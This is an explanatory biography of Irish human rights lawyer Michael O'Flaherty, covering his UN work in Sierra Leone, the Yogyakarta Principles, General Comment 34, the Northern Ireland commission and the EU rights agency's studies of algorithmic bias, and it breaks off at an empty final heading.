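# Michael O'Flaherty: a career from Irish human rights lawyer to Council of Europe Commissioner

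## How did O'Flaherty come to human rights work, and what did he do for the United Nations?

Michael O'Flaherty, born in Galway in 1959, is an Irish human rights lawyer and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. The Council is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Parliamentary Assembly elected him in January 2024, and he took office that April for a six-year term, which the Council of Europe's *Biography* describes as non-renewable. The fullest account of his earlier career is the CV he submitted for that election, which the Council of Europe (2023) published. It is a candidate's account of himself, and other sources confirm some parts of it better than others.

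### Three human rights systems

O'Flaherty has worked in three systems that outsiders often confuse. One of them, the United Nations system, is worldwide. States join treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), and committees of independent experts monitor whether they comply. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) serves as the committees' secretariat. The UN also sends missions to countries at war, and some of these missions include human rights staff.

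The Council of Europe oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. The court in Strasbourg that applies the Convention issues judgments that bind the state concerned, but the Commissioner is not a judge and cannot issue binding judgments. The European Union has 27 members and its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Its Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in Vienna, which O'Flaherty directed from 2015 to 2023, does research and gives advice. Ireland belongs to the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the EU, while Ukraine and Turkey belong only to the first two.

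A treaty binds the states that join it, but an expert's interpretation of the treaty does not by itself bind them. Article 14 of the ICCPR guarantees a fair trial. In the late 1990s Asma Jahangir, the UN's independent expert on unlawful executions, concluded that a state which executes someone after an unfair trial also violates the right to life. The United Nations' *Situation of human rights in Sierra Leone* (1999) repeats her view and lists Sierra Leone among the countries that had reportedly passed death sentences after unfair trials. Sierra Leone had accepted article 14 but was not obliged to accept Jahangir's reading. Still, a government that rejects such a reading has to answer reasoning that courts and other states may adopt. O'Flaherty later drafted one of the "general comments" that the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the ICCPR, publishes on what the treaty's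 provisions mean. These comments carry more authority than one expert's opinion, but they are not treaties either.

### Law, theology and a change of career

O'Flaherty took a law degree at University College Dublin in 1980 and qualified as a solicitor in 1983. The Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome awarded him degrees in philosophy in 1984 and theology in 1987, so he probably had little time to practise law in between. He said in a 2024 interview for Irish Legal News' *Lawyer of the Month* that his interest in human rights began earlier, when law lecturers at what was then University College Galway, including Kevin Boyle, "ignited a fire" in him for the subject.

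From 1987 to 1992 he worked as a Catholic priest, with young people, prisoners and a local community. In The Irish Times' *Careless racism about Travellers in Ireland needs to be confronted* (2024), he said that his parents had told him to make himself useful, and that the Church seemed a meaningful way to do so because at school he had admired priests who had worked in Nigeria during its civil war. A few years after his ordination he realised that the priesthood was not for him, for personal reasons and because of "issues I had with the church". He said the road he then took led him more explicitly into human rights. In Business Post's *From priesthood to world peace* he described priesthood as a natural direction for an Irish child of the time who wanted to contribute to society. Irish Legal News dates his departure to 1990, but the CV, which is more precise, dates the end of his pastoral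 work to 1992 and his retirement from the priesthood to 1993, when he took up international work.

He received master's degrees in international relations and in human rights from the University of Amsterdam in 1993 and joined the UN the same year. In 2019, the National University of Ireland awarded him a higher doctorate in laws based on his publications.

### Bosnia and Geneva, 1993 to 1998

His first employer was the UN Centre for Human Rights in Geneva, which later became part of OHCHR. He was its desk officer for the former Yugoslavia and, according to the Council of Europe CV, established the UN's first human rights field office in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The University of Galway's *Professor Michael O'Flaherty appointed Adjunct Professor* also credits him with the Bosnian mission and dates it to 1994, a year before the war there ended.

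In 1995 he became secretary of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, the group of experts that monitors the UN's treaty against racism. He spent a year in this staff role, organising the committee's work without a vote. States later elected him as a member of a similar committee.

He returned to Bosnia in 1996, this time to Sarajevo, to advise on human rights under the Dayton accords, which had ended the war. OHCHR lent him to the Office of the High Representative, the international official in charge of carrying out the accords' civilian terms, and he was also the local contact for the UN's special rapporteur on the former Yugoslavia. The accords made human rights law part of the settlement and created a Human Rights Chamber, which ruled on complaints under the European Convention and fifteen other treaties, according to Manfred Nowak's CV in the same Council of Europe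 file. Nowak was one of the Chamber's judges and later O'Flaherty's Austrian rival in the 2024 election. O'Flaherty co-edited a book on the protection of human rights in post-war Bosnia, published in 1998.

In 1997 and 1998, between UN contracts, he worked as a consultant. He started a working group on victims' rights among the organisations campaigning for an International Criminal Court, and wrote a plan for reviving the Irish Centre for Human Rights in Galway.

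### Sierra Leone, 1998 to 2000

The UN's peacekeeping department then sent him to Sierra Leone to set up and lead the human rights section of its mission there. *Negotiating peace in Sierra Leone* (Hayner, 2007) dates the civil war to 1991, when the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel force, entered the country from Liberia. Soldiers overthrew the elected government in May 1997 and invited the RUF to join them in power. In early 1998 ECOMOG, a mainly Nigerian West African force, drove both out of the capital, Freetown, and restored President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah. The rebels fought on in the north and east.

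UN staff could not reach many of the places under attack, so they worked from hospital records and survivors' accounts. The United Nations' *Fifth Report of the Secretary General on the Situation in Sierra Leone*, from June 1998, takes its figures from Connaught Hospital in Freetown, which admitted 225 people with war wounds between 6 April and 21 May. All but one were reportedly civilians. A quarter were amputees and half had deep lacerations. The patients said that for every person who reached the hospital, about five others were dead or missing. That ratio would mean more than a thousand further victims, but it was based on the survivors' impressions, not a count.

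At that stage the UN had one human rights adviser in the country, whom the Secretary-General did not name and whose main tasks included observing the government's treason trials. The Security Council created a full observer mission later in 1998, with a human rights unit of five officers. The unit monitored and reported on human rights, intervened with the parties in individual cases or on wider problems, and trained the police and local organisations. It wrote weekly and monthly internal reports, and the Secretary-General used the findings in his own reports to the Security Council. O'Flaherty writes in his CV that there was no established method for this sort of mission and that he had to devise one.

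In January 1999 the rebels overran much of Freetown and the UN evacuated the mission to Guinea. Human rights officers returned in late January, while the fighting continued, to interview victims. According to the United Nations, the officers held the rebels ultimately responsible for the fighting and for most of the civilian casualties. Most estimates put total casualties at between 3,000 and 5,000, and the officers feared that at least 2,000 of these were civilians. Child-care agencies reported some 2,000 children missing. The officers also collected accounts of summary executions by ECOMOG soldiers, and on 3 February members of the team saw men in ECOMOG uniforms carry one out at Connaught Hospital. The Secretary-General reported this to the Security Council, even though ECOMOG was keeping the government in power and had offered to guarantee the safety of UN observers.

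O'Flaherty has recalled sitting in tears on a veranda in Freetown, listening to artillery in the hills, while the world seemed interested only in the war in Kosovo.

After ECOMOG retook the town of Masiaka, human rights officers went there and gathered testimony of killings and mutilations. The head of the UN mission, Francis Okelo, then met the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, and gave the RUF delegation a memorandum on human rights. The RUF promised an internal investigation. On the government's side, ECOMOG's commanders set up a committee to look into complaints against their own soldiers and the Civil Defence Force, a militia that fought alongside them. Despite these steps, ill-treatment of civilians continued, and the militia kept recruiting children, including some it had already released. O'Flaherty says only that interventions with the fighting forces were "sometimes successful", and that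 they saved lives and freed children from captivity. The High Commissioner's 1999 report describes pledges and committees but gives no figure for children freed.

**The Lomé talks and the amnesty.** Peace talks opened in Lomé, the capital of Togo, in April 1999. The government was weak, since the rebels held more than two-thirds of the country and Nigeria had warned that it would probably withdraw its troops. The rebels had good reason to fear the courts. Months earlier, the government had executed 24 people over the 1997 coup, and Sankoh was appealing against a death sentence.

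According to his CV, O'Flaherty ensured that human rights groups took part in the talks. Hayner, who interviewed many of those involved, confirms that the groups were there as observers and that the UN, the United States and Britain shared the cost of bringing them. When the RUF suddenly went back on points it had agreed to, several observers took its leaders out for the evening and argued with them so fiercely that they nearly came to blows. The next day the RUF gave way.

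They had no such effect on the amnesty. The two sides settled it in a political committee that few outsiders could follow. Solomon Berewa, the attorney-general who led the government's delegation, told Hayner, "They didn't ask for an amnesty; we suggested it." The final text gave Sankoh a free pardon and protected fighters on all sides from prosecution for anything they had done in pursuit of their objectives since March 1991.

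Almost everyone Hayner spoke to accepted that there would have been no agreement without some amnesty. O'Flaherty did not dispute this. In a 2005 paper that she quotes, he wrote that neither local nor UN human rights workers had ever demanded comprehensive and immediate prosecutions. He objected to the breadth of the amnesty. The negotiators could have excluded war crimes and crimes against humanity, made protection depend on cooperation with a truth commission, or added an international inquiry. He wrote that they had explored none of these options, and that this may reflect "a failure of imagination".

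Hayner agrees that a narrower amnesty may have been possible, but she spreads the blame more widely. She found that most human rights advocates insisted on no amnesty at all, which left the mediators few options. A paper setting out ways to limit the amnesty reportedly appeared only a few days before the signing, and one civil society delegate admitted that his side had known nothing of the alternatives. Her account seems more likely, since it draws on people from several sides, whereas O'Flaherty was defending a group that included him and his staff.

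The UN settled its position very late. In mid-1999 headquarters sent its representatives guidelines under which the UN could not condone amnesties for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Some of Okelo's senior colleagues, including human rights staff, did not know of the guidelines or learned of them at the last minute. At the signing on 7 July, Okelo wrote beside his signature that the UN understood the amnesty not to cover such crimes. Sankoh, who had already signed, asked, "Are you going to try us?" and nobody answered. Human Rights Watch, which condemned the amnesty, says it helped persuade the UN to deny the amnesty international recognition.

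In May 2000 Sankoh's guards shot dead more than 20 protesters outside his house, and the authorities arrested him. The government asked the UN for a court, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone began work in 2002. Two years later its judges ruled that the Lomé amnesty had no effect on their jurisdiction. They relied on customary international law, the rules that bind states through accepted practice, and not on Okelo's note, whose legal value lawyers in the prosecutor's office doubted. According to his CV, O'Flaherty was a prosecution witness in all the trials at the court, including that of Charles Taylor, the Liberian president.

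The accord also provided for a Truth and Reconciliation Commission, and O'Flaherty writes that he "began the processes" that led to it. Others can also claim credit. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, records in *Sierra Leone moments of truth* that it and Forum of Conscience, a Sierra Leonean organisation, called for such a commission in mid-1998. Hayner, citing O'Flaherty's research, traces the plan to a coalition of local organisations and UN staff in early 1999. The coalition wanted a "truth, justice and reconciliation" commission with power to recommend prosecutions, but a national conference dropped "justice" from the title. At Lomé, the RUF resisted a first draft that named only the RUF, but accepted the text once it covered every side.

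The UN's role is clearer in the work that followed. Its human rights office (OHCHR) ran workshops and public consultations and brought in consultants to help draft the terms of reference, and parliament passed the law in early 2000. According to Human Rights Watch's *Sierra Leone*, OHCHR led the effort to set up the commission, and the UN mission's human rights section treated it as a priority. Renewed fighting delayed the commission's start until 2002. It then took more than 9,000 statements and finished its report in late 2004. The accord allowed 90 days to create the national human rights commission, which O'Flaherty also counts among the results of his work, but this took until late 2006.

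After leaving the UN, O'Flaherty assessed this work in *Sierra Leone's peace process* (2004), which covers the years 1998 to 2000. He concludes that the human rights community, in which he includes the UN programme, contributed substantially to peace-building, but he also analyses goals that it failed to reach. His favourable verdict should be read with his own participation in mind.

### Asia, the Pacific and Florence

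In 2000 O'Flaherty moved back to Geneva to coordinate OHCHR's Asia-Pacific team. This was a management job, further removed from the interviews and hospital visits of his work in Freetown, though he often returned to Sierra Leone on the High Commissioner's behalf. By his own account, the only detailed one of this period, he guided the office's work on Timor-Leste, Afghanistan and China, set up its first field programmes in the Pacific, and ran the secretariat for human rights consultations among the region's governments.

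His last UN staff post, in 2002 and 2003, was at UNICEF's Innocenti Research Centre in Florence. He led its research on child protection and headed a team that drafted guidelines which, he writes, the European Union later adopted. He also helped prepare Council of Europe guidelines against child trafficking. In 2003 he left for a professorship at the University of Nottingham, where the UN's human rights field missions became one of his main research subjects.

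## How did he shape human rights law as a UN expert and professor?

O'Flaherty became Professor of Applied Human Rights at the University of Nottingham and co-director of its law school's Human Rights Law Centre. The University of Galway's *NUI Galway Appoints Michael O'Flaherty as Professor of Human Rights* and his CV both date his arrival to 2003. But according to the University of Nottingham's *Protecting freedom of speech* (2011), he held UN posts until December 2003, so he may have spent only a few weeks of that year at the university.

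His main research project addressed a problem he had met in Sierra Leone, where he found no established method for running a human rights mission. He won a large grant and led a team that worked with UN bodies for several years to study the UN's human rights field operations around the world. The team produced manuals, training materials and academic work, and in 2007 O'Flaherty edited a book on the law, theory and practice of such missions. In the Council of Europe CV, he credits the project with helping to give field work a clear professional identity. He names no mission that changed its methods as a result, so it is hard to tell how much difference the manuals made.

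He had also been writing about the UN's treaty committees for a decade. In 1994 he published an article on the Human Rights Committee's examination of Ireland's first report, and he followed it a year later with a book, written with Liz Heffernan, on the ICCPR and Irish law. His guide to practice before the committees reached a second edition in 2002. He counts nine books and some 70 articles, chapters and other publications in total.

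### On the Human Rights Committee, 2004 to 2012

O'Flaherty served two terms on the UN Human Rights Committee, later as a vice-chair, while working as a professor. The states that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) elect the Committee's 18 members. It meets three times a year for four weeks at a time, which leaves members time for another job.

Much of the Committee's work is reviewing states. Each government reports on how it applies the treaty, and the Committee questions its representatives, then publishes "concluding observations" with criticisms and recommendations. The Committee also decides complaints from individuals against states that have accepted an optional protocol allowing them, and calls these decisions "Views". In *Mavlonov v. Uzbekistan*, for example, it found that the state had violated the rights of a Tajik-language newspaper's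 readers as well as its producers by banning the paper. The Committee's general comments draw on both kinds of work.

By his own count, O'Flaherty was rapporteur for 67 Views and 40 sets of concluding observations, or about eight decisions and five country reviews a year. A rapporteur prepares the text, but the Committee adopts it collectively, so these figures show how much he worked, not how often his opinion prevailed. The Committee also could not make governments comply. In 2010 the United Nations recorded that a Committee member was arranging meetings with states that had ignored the Committee's Views or given unsatisfactory replies. The Committee also had 24 state reports and 398 complaints waiting for its attention.

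### The Yogyakarta Principles

In November 2006 a group of human rights specialists met at Gadjah Mada University in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, to work out what existing law requires of states on sexual orientation and gender identity. O'Flaherty was the rapporteur. After the meeting, 29 experts from 25 countries unanimously adopted the *Yogyakarta Principles* and launched them on 26 March 2007.

No government negotiated the text. Sanders (2008), in *The Role of the Yogyakarta Principles*, described a UN in which many states opposed recognition in the political bodies, where governments vote, while the treaty committees and the UN's other independent experts were making progress. Governments would probably have rejected such a text or weakened it badly. The experts avoided this by writing it themselves, but as a result no state had agreed to be bound by it.

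Critics' main objection to the Principles is that the experts presented the law they wanted as law that states had already accepted, since the ICCPR mentions neither sexual orientation nor gender identity. In 2008 O'Flaherty and John Fisher, who worked for the non-governmental organisation ARC International, defended a more modest reading in *Sexual orientation, gender identity and International Human Rights Law*. They described the Principles as an attempt to identify the obligations that states already have towards all people, whatever their sexual orientation or gender identity. On this view the treaties promise rights to everyone, so no new treaty is needed to show that gay or transgender people hold them too. O'Flaherty and Fisher compared the Principles with the law of the time and with the conditions in which the people concerned lived, and expected them to influence campaigning and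 legal development.

This reply is stronger for some rights than for others. O'Flaherty told the Committee in March 2011 that sexual orientation had come up in its work on privacy, non-discrimination, and freedom of association, assembly and movement. He could not recall the Committee linking it directly with freedom of expression, and knew of no practice on gender identity in that field. An expert could therefore restate the law on privacy with some confidence, but had to argue by extension when it came to freedom of expression.

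The UN Human Rights Committee was then drafting its new general comment on expression, and someone had proposed that it mention "forms of expression of sexual orientation and gender identity" alongside dress (*Summary record of the 2788th meeting*, 2011). Ahmed Fathalla saw no connection with a paragraph about forms of expression, Krister Thelin thought a matter of substance did not belong there, and Christine Chanet found it reductive to tie sexual orientation to particular forms of expression. O'Flaherty replied that gender identity covered far more than clothing, but he gave way, and the Committee kept "dress" and dropped the proposed phrase. The Principles did not carry over into the Committee's own work, even though O'Flaherty, their rapporteur, was drafting the text.

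In his CV, O'Flaherty writes that the Principles have influenced law, policy and practice at the Council of Europe, at the UN and in states worldwide. An experts' text can have such effects because it gives sympathetic judges and officials a reasoned source to cite, though it gives unsympathetic ones no reason to change their position.

### General Comment 34

Article 19 of the ICCPR protects freedom of opinion and expression. The UN Human Rights Committee had last explained it in 1983, in four paragraphs that did not anticipate communication over the internet (McGonagle, 2011, *Human Rights Committee*). In March 2009, the Committee began discussing a replacement, with O'Flaherty as rapporteur and principal drafter.

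He collected suggestions for General Comment 34 from governments, campaigners, academics and national human rights bodies, and presented them to his colleagues paragraph by paragraph. More than 300 had arrived by March 2011, which he called unprecedented for the Committee, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 2782nd meeting* (2011). Yuji Iwasawa, the Japanese member, had expected more of them to come from states. The Committee adopted the comment on 21 July 2011. Accounts from that month give it 54 paragraphs, as in the unedited advance text, but the final version has 52, as ISHR's *Human Rights Committee adopts General Comment 34 on freedom of expression* records.

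**The test for restricting speech.** Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No.34*, states may never restrict the freedom to hold an opinion. They may restrict its expression, but only if they meet every part of a test:

- A law must provide for the restriction. People must be able to find the law and understand what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion.
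- The restriction must serve an aim that article 19 lists: respect for the rights or reputations of others, or the protection of national security, public order, public health or morals.
- It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. This means that the state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

A state that restricts expression must identify the precise threat and show "a direct and immediate connection" between the threat and what someone said or wrote. The Committee also refused to apply a "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities when it judges such restrictions.

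Suppose a government blocks an entire news site because one article urges readers to attack a religious minority. The government must first point to a clear, public law. A statute that let a minister block any site at will would not qualify. The aim is legitimate, since the block protects other people's rights, and article 20 of the ICCPR obliges states to prohibit incitement to violence on religious grounds. But a ban under article 20 must also pass the article 19 test, so the government has to show that the article creates a real danger and that a narrower measure would not remove it. If taking down the article would be enough, blocking the whole site is disproportionate. Restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and a state may not shut a site merely because it criticises the government.

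The United States asked about sites devoted entirely to crime or child pornography. Members did not want to list the kinds of site that states could close, so they relied on the word "generally" and on the rule they had already adopted for newspapers. That rule allows a ban on a whole publication only where the unlawful content cannot be separated from the rest.

O'Flaherty had argued since 2010 that the comment must cover new media, including Facebook and Twitter, as UN Geneva (2010) reported. In March 2011 he brought the Committee a paragraph by Rolf Weber, a law professor in Zurich, on how the internet and mobile phones had changed communication. Nigel Rodley, the British member, objected that it described technology without telling states to do anything. O'Flaherty presented a new version the next day, which required states to foster the independence of the new media and ensure individuals'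 access to them. The Committee adopted it at once, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 2790th meeting* (2011).

The paragraph on restricting websites was more contentious in July. Chanet, the French member, objected that the Committee had never considered the matter in a complaint or a country review and was "improvising law". The Romanian member, Iulia Motoc, did not want the paragraph to rely on statements by other UN experts. O'Flaherty called it "a logical extrapolation" from the principles on older media, and took states' lack of objection to its approach as an endorsement. Others said that the Committee could not wait for cases while technology changed so quickly, and Helen Keller mentioned social media's role in the Arab uprisings that year. These exchanges appear in the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 2818th meeting* (2011).

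Chanet was partly right about the Committee's method, but she overstated her point. The published comment cites earlier conclusions on Syria for the rule against closing sites that criticise the government, but it cites no precedent for the rule on generic bans. O'Flaherty's defence is convincing for the rule on generic bans, because that rule extends what the Committee had said about newspapers. It is less convincing for the duty to ensure access to new media, which has no obvious equivalent in print.

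He was stricter about other proposals. Commentators wanted a paragraph protecting whistle-blowers, and he sympathised, but he told the Committee that the treaty and its own practice gave it too little basis for one. He advised against a sentence on the state's role in making internet service providers respect free expression, because he doubted that a state could be required to enforce pluralism and because no government had had the chance to comment. He also had reservations about a warning that wider surveillance could discourage people from speaking and expose journalists' sources, since surveillance was sometimes permissible and the Committee had recommended it as an alternative to detaining terrorism suspects. None of the three proposals survived. The comment therefore contains much about what governments may do to websites but little about the companies that run them, beyond a general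 duty on states to protect people from private interference where the rights can apply between private parties.

Committee members also disagreed about whether states should abolish criminal defamation. One warned that in some countries criminals owned newspapers and used them to smear opponents. The reply, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Adopts General Comment on the Right to Freedom* (2011), was that any retreat would contradict the Committee's earlier decisions. In the end the Committee asked states to consider decriminalisation, to keep criminal law for the most serious cases, and never to imprison anyone for defamation.

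Some members wanted to reject blasphemy laws completely, while others thought them legitimate. O'Flaherty redrafted the paragraph during the meeting until all could accept it. Under the agreed wording, blasphemy laws are incompatible with the treaty except where article 20 requires a ban on incitement, and even then a law may not favour one religion or punish criticism of religious leaders. Coliver, in *Article 19*, thought this one of the most dramatic advances in the text. She noted that four of the 18 members came from North African states in the Organisation of Islamic Conference, which had been lobbying another UN body to call for laws against the defamation of religion.

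Three states wanted to delete the paragraph on "memory laws", which punish people for what they say about past events, and a fourth wanted to strengthen it. The Committee kept the paragraph but moved the term "memory laws" to a footnote. In response to Germany, it also replaced "past events" with "historical facts". It removed two sentences on hate speech from the end of the comment because Germany considered the term "hate speech" imprecise.

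A less conspicuous change concerned public morals. The draft quoted a 1982 decision, *Hertzberg v. Finland*, which stressed how much moral standards differ between societies. In that case, the Committee had accepted Finland's restrictions on broadcasts about homosexuality. O'Flaherty agreed with colleagues that the Committee's later decisions had made the quotation outdated, and proposed that states should interpret moral limits in light of the universality of human rights and the principle of non-discrimination. The Committee adopted this wording. It makes moral disapproval a weaker ground for censoring gay or transgender people, and may matter more in practice than the phrase he had given up in March.

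### Is the comment binding?

Article 19 binds states, but the Committee's interpretation of it does not, although the Open Society Justice Initiative's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011) calls the comment "binding on more than 165 countries". The Committee's members did not claim that their interpretation was binding. During the July debate, Fabián Salvioli, who supported the website paragraph, described a general comment as a way to help states comply with obligations they already had.

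Governments also contested the draft. The United States argued that article 19 gave journalists no right to conceal their sources. Every other commentator on the point disagreed, and the Committee adopted a "limited" privilege. Japan repeatedly asked the Committee to replace "must" with weaker verbs. The Committee refused to change every instance but accepted "should" in several places.

Coliver, who worked for the same organisation, was more careful. She wrote that the comment would carry strong weight before courts and influence legal standards, especially in the Middle East and Asia, where people have no regional human rights court. An early case suggests she was right about its influence. In March 2011 the Committee approved the paragraphs that recognise a right of access to information held by public bodies. In May it upheld that right in a case brought by a citizen of Kyrgyzstan who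 had asked for statistics on executions, and Coliver thought the drafting had probably affected the outcome.

The comment has practical force mainly because the Committee that wrote it also reviews states and decides complaints. A government that departs from the comment can therefore expect criticism when the Committee reviews it. The government can still disregard the criticism, though doing so will hurt its reputation somewhat.

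O'Flaherty said that the Committee had produced "as strong a statement as was possible". During Britain's scandal over journalists hacking phones, he presented the comment to the University of Nottingham as a reminder that states should regulate the media only in exceptional cases. He published an article on the comment in the *Human Rights Law Review* in 2012, writing as both a participant and a scholar, as he had on Sierra Leone and the Yogyakarta Principles.

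### Treaty-body reform and the Galway chair

The backlog of reports and complaints was part of a wider problem. Governments must report separately to the committee for each human rights treaty they have joined. O'Flaherty, who had worked for one of these committees and sat on another, organised two years of international consultations on strengthening them. The consultations became known as the Dublin Process, which the University of Galway confirms he initiated.

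He drafted the outcome document himself. According to his CV, a later UN General Assembly resolution on the subject drew "heavily" on it for its action points. If so, his proposals reached a body in which governments vote, whereas the Yogyakarta Principles were deliberately kept away from such a body. But only he makes this claim about the resolution, and similar wording would not by itself show who persuaded the governments.

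He left the Human Rights Committee in 2012. That December, the National University of Ireland, Galway, appointed him Professor of Human Rights Law and director of its Irish Centre for Human Rights, whose revival he had planned as a consultant in the 1990s. He succeeded William Schabas as director. Ray Murphy co-directed the centre with him until 2013, when he left the human rights commission in Belfast, which he had run since October 2011. He then held only the Galway post for about two years, before moving to Vienna in 2015 to direct the EU's rights agency.

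## What did he do as head of the Northern Ireland commission and the EU rights agency?

As head of the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission (NIHRC), O'Flaherty led a body that could take a government to court, a power he had lacked on the UN Human Rights Committee. The commission originated in the Belfast (Good Friday) Agreement of 1998, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland, and began work in 1999. It reviews the law, advises ministers, carries out investigations and helps people bring cases. Since a 2007 change in the law, it has also been able to sue in its own name.

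Owen Paterson, the UK minister responsible for Northern Ireland, announced O'Flaherty's appointment as Chief Commissioner on 18 July 2011. According to the University of Nottingham, his term was to last five years, and seven new commissioners joined at the same time.

### The adoption case

The best-documented matter of his term concerned a 1987 law on who could apply to adopt a child. Married couples could apply together, and a single person could apply alone, regardless of sexual orientation. Unmarried couples could not apply together, and a person in a civil partnership could not apply at all. *Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's Application* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland, describes a lesbian woman, known as C, who wanted to adopt and to enter a civil partnership with her partner, but the partnership would have made her ineligible to adopt.

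The commission argued that the law discriminated against such people in their private and family life. John Larkin, Northern Ireland's Attorney General, defended the law for the health department. He argued that the commission could not sue without a real victim, and that the department could prefer families headed by a man and a woman, as he said the public did. The High Court ruled against the department in October 2012. The judge held that nobody has a right to adopt, but that refusing even to consider a couple because of their status does not help children and reduces the number of possible parents.

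The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in June 2013. It found that C was a victim, and saw considerable weight in the argument that the commission could have sued even if nobody like her had come forward. The health minister, Edwin Poots, then asked the UK Supreme Court for permission to appeal. The court refused in October 2013, as PinkNews' *UK Supreme Court rejects Northern Ireland Health Minister's appeal against gay adoption* (2013) reported. Unmarried couples and civil partners could now apply to adopt.

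O'Flaherty cannot take all the credit for the case, because C swore her statement in June 2011, before the British government announced his appointment. The commission must therefore have been preparing the case under his predecessor, Monica McWilliams. O'Flaherty does not mention the case in the CV that the Council of Europe published. Instead, he lists his visits to every town in Northern Ireland, visits by senior UN and Council of Europe officials, human rights training for civil servants, and a renewed discussion of how to deal with the crimes of the conflict.

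### Resignation, and a dispute over the past

On 16 August 2013 he told his fellow commissioners that he would leave "for personal reasons" on 31 October, according to NIHRC's *Chief Commissioner resigns from post* (2013). He had served about two years of his five-year term. In the Northern Ireland Office's *Chief Commissioner of the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission resigns*, the UK government praised his efforts to build links across the community, though farewell statements are rarely critical.

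In November, by then working only in Galway, he clashed with Larkin again. The Attorney General had suggested drawing a line under crimes from before the 1998 agreement. O'Flaherty replied, in the University of Galway's *Professor Michael O'Flaherty describes comments by Northern Ireland Attorney General John Larkin* (2013), that "unconditional amnesties can never be countenanced". His wording did not rule out conditional amnesties, and in Sierra Leone too he had objected to the breadth of an amnesty rather than to all amnesties. He wanted the authorities to return to a 2009 plan by Archbishop Robert Eames and Denis Bradley for a Legacy Commission that would oversee the search for truth and justice. A few weeks earlier, the NIHRC had called for a fresh look at the same plan.

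### The EU's rights agency

FRA covers many more people than the NIHRC but cannot do what the NIHRC did for C. It does research, gives advice and trains officials, but it does not decide complaints. A refugee beaten by border guards must go to a national court and perhaps later to the European Court of Human Rights. FRA can show how often such abuse happens and recommend a remedy, but a government may ignore the recommendation.

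FRA's Management Board chose O'Flaherty in September 2015, and he started on 16 December. The board reappointed him in 2020 for three years. According to FRA (2023), the last day of his term was 15 December 2023, though some accounts date his departure to 2024.

He arrived at FRA during the refugee crisis and wanted the agency to be relevant "to real issues in real time", according to L24, a Lithuanian news site. FRA planned monthly reports on the crisis, and he hoped to extend its mandate to police and criminal justice. In May 2016 he told members of the European Parliament that 2015 had been "undoubtedly a bad year" for rights. EUobserver's *2015 was 'a bad year' for EU human rights* linked this largely to Europe's handling of refugees. Migration was still among his priorities at the end of his term. In September 2023 he visited the Italian island of Lampedusa, where large numbers of asylum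 seekers were landing, and called the situation "dreadful". By then FRA had found a worrying number of errors in large migration databases, some of them serious for the people concerned, such as a child registered as an adult.

He also founded the Fundamental Rights Forum, a gathering held every two years. In his CV he calls it the largest regular human rights event in the EU and says it helped him build partnerships, including with religious communities. He does not name any law or policy that came out of it. The Management Board, which had twice appointed him, thanked him for his "dedication and leadership".

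### Two studies of artificial intelligence

O'Flaherty thought human rights lawyers had talked a lot about artificial intelligence (AI) without showing how their standards applied to it. FRA's staff tried to show this in two large studies, and he wrote the forewords.

FRA's *Getting the Future Right* (2020) draws on interviews with 91 officials and company employees about their use of AI, and with ten outside experts. The research focused on social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. All the officials and employees knew that data protection was an issue, and most knew that AI could discriminate, but many were unsure what the law on either required. They knew less about other rights, such as social security or access to justice. Organisations that tested their systems mostly checked technical matters. *Protection of fundamental rights in the EU legal framework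 for artificial intelligence* (Kolman, 2025) quotes an employee of an Estonian company who said that they had looked at "whether the system is profitable" and not really at the legal aspects.

A Dutch official pointed out that an organisation that holds no data on people's ethnicity cannot easily check whether its system sorts them by ethnicity. Leaving ethnicity out does not prevent such sorting, because other data can stand in for it. O'Flaherty gave the example of shoe size, which a program can use to tell men from women.

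FRA recommended that the EU consider requiring any public body or company to assess an AI system's impact on all fundamental rights before using it. FRA's hundred or so interviews can show that people overlook rights, but not how common this is across Europe.

The second study, FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), was experimental. Half of it dealt with software used to decide where police patrol. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, so if the software sends them where past records show the most crime, its predictions affect the records it is later trained on. This feedback loop can make a small imbalance grow.

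The researchers simulated two city districts with equal crime, starting with 20% of patrols in the first and 80% in the second. A simple rule that allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept this split indefinitely, never correcting the original mistake. A basic machine-learning model sent every patrol to the second district within about 40 weeks. Even when patrols started out equal, the model eventually sent them all to one district. Chance alone determined which one, with each district receiving all the patrols in five of ten runs.

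Some remedies helped. If victims in both districts report crime equally often, the records depend less on where the police are. Programmers can also restrict extreme predictions. But in a second simulation, with 25 districts, the software came to exaggerate crime in the five worst districts even when its initial data were accurate.

FRA acknowledged that no police officer could overrule the computer in these simulations. Its researchers also could not test the commercial products that police forces buy. The simulations showed how a feedback loop can arise, but not how often one does. O'Flaherty was less careful in FRA's *Automating Human Rights?* (2022), an interview recorded at a technology conference in Lisbon. He said that the loops were sending police to "literally the wrong bits of the city", and a listener could easily have thought he meant a real city.

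For the other half of the study, the researchers built nine programs to detect offensive posts, three each in English, German and Italian. They trained them on social media posts that people had labelled, then tested them on thousands of invented sentences that differed only in the group they named. On average, the English programs gave "I am Christian" a 5% probability of being offensive, "I am Jewish" 33% and "I am Muslim" 72%.

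The programs had learned from posts in which words such as "Muslim" often appeared alongside abuse, so they treated the words themselves as signs of abuse. A platform that relied on them would delete harmless posts by the people it meant to protect and miss real threats. One program rated "Kill all Europeans" 73% likely to be offensive, but only 45% once the researchers added "love".

The results varied considerably between programs and languages, and FRA warned that they might not apply to other systems. The researchers had also judged which test sentences were offensive without the context a human moderator might have. The comparison between groups is still sound, because the sentences were otherwise identical. FRA accepted that large platforms need software to find suspect posts, but wanted people to make the final decision.

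### The Dublin speech

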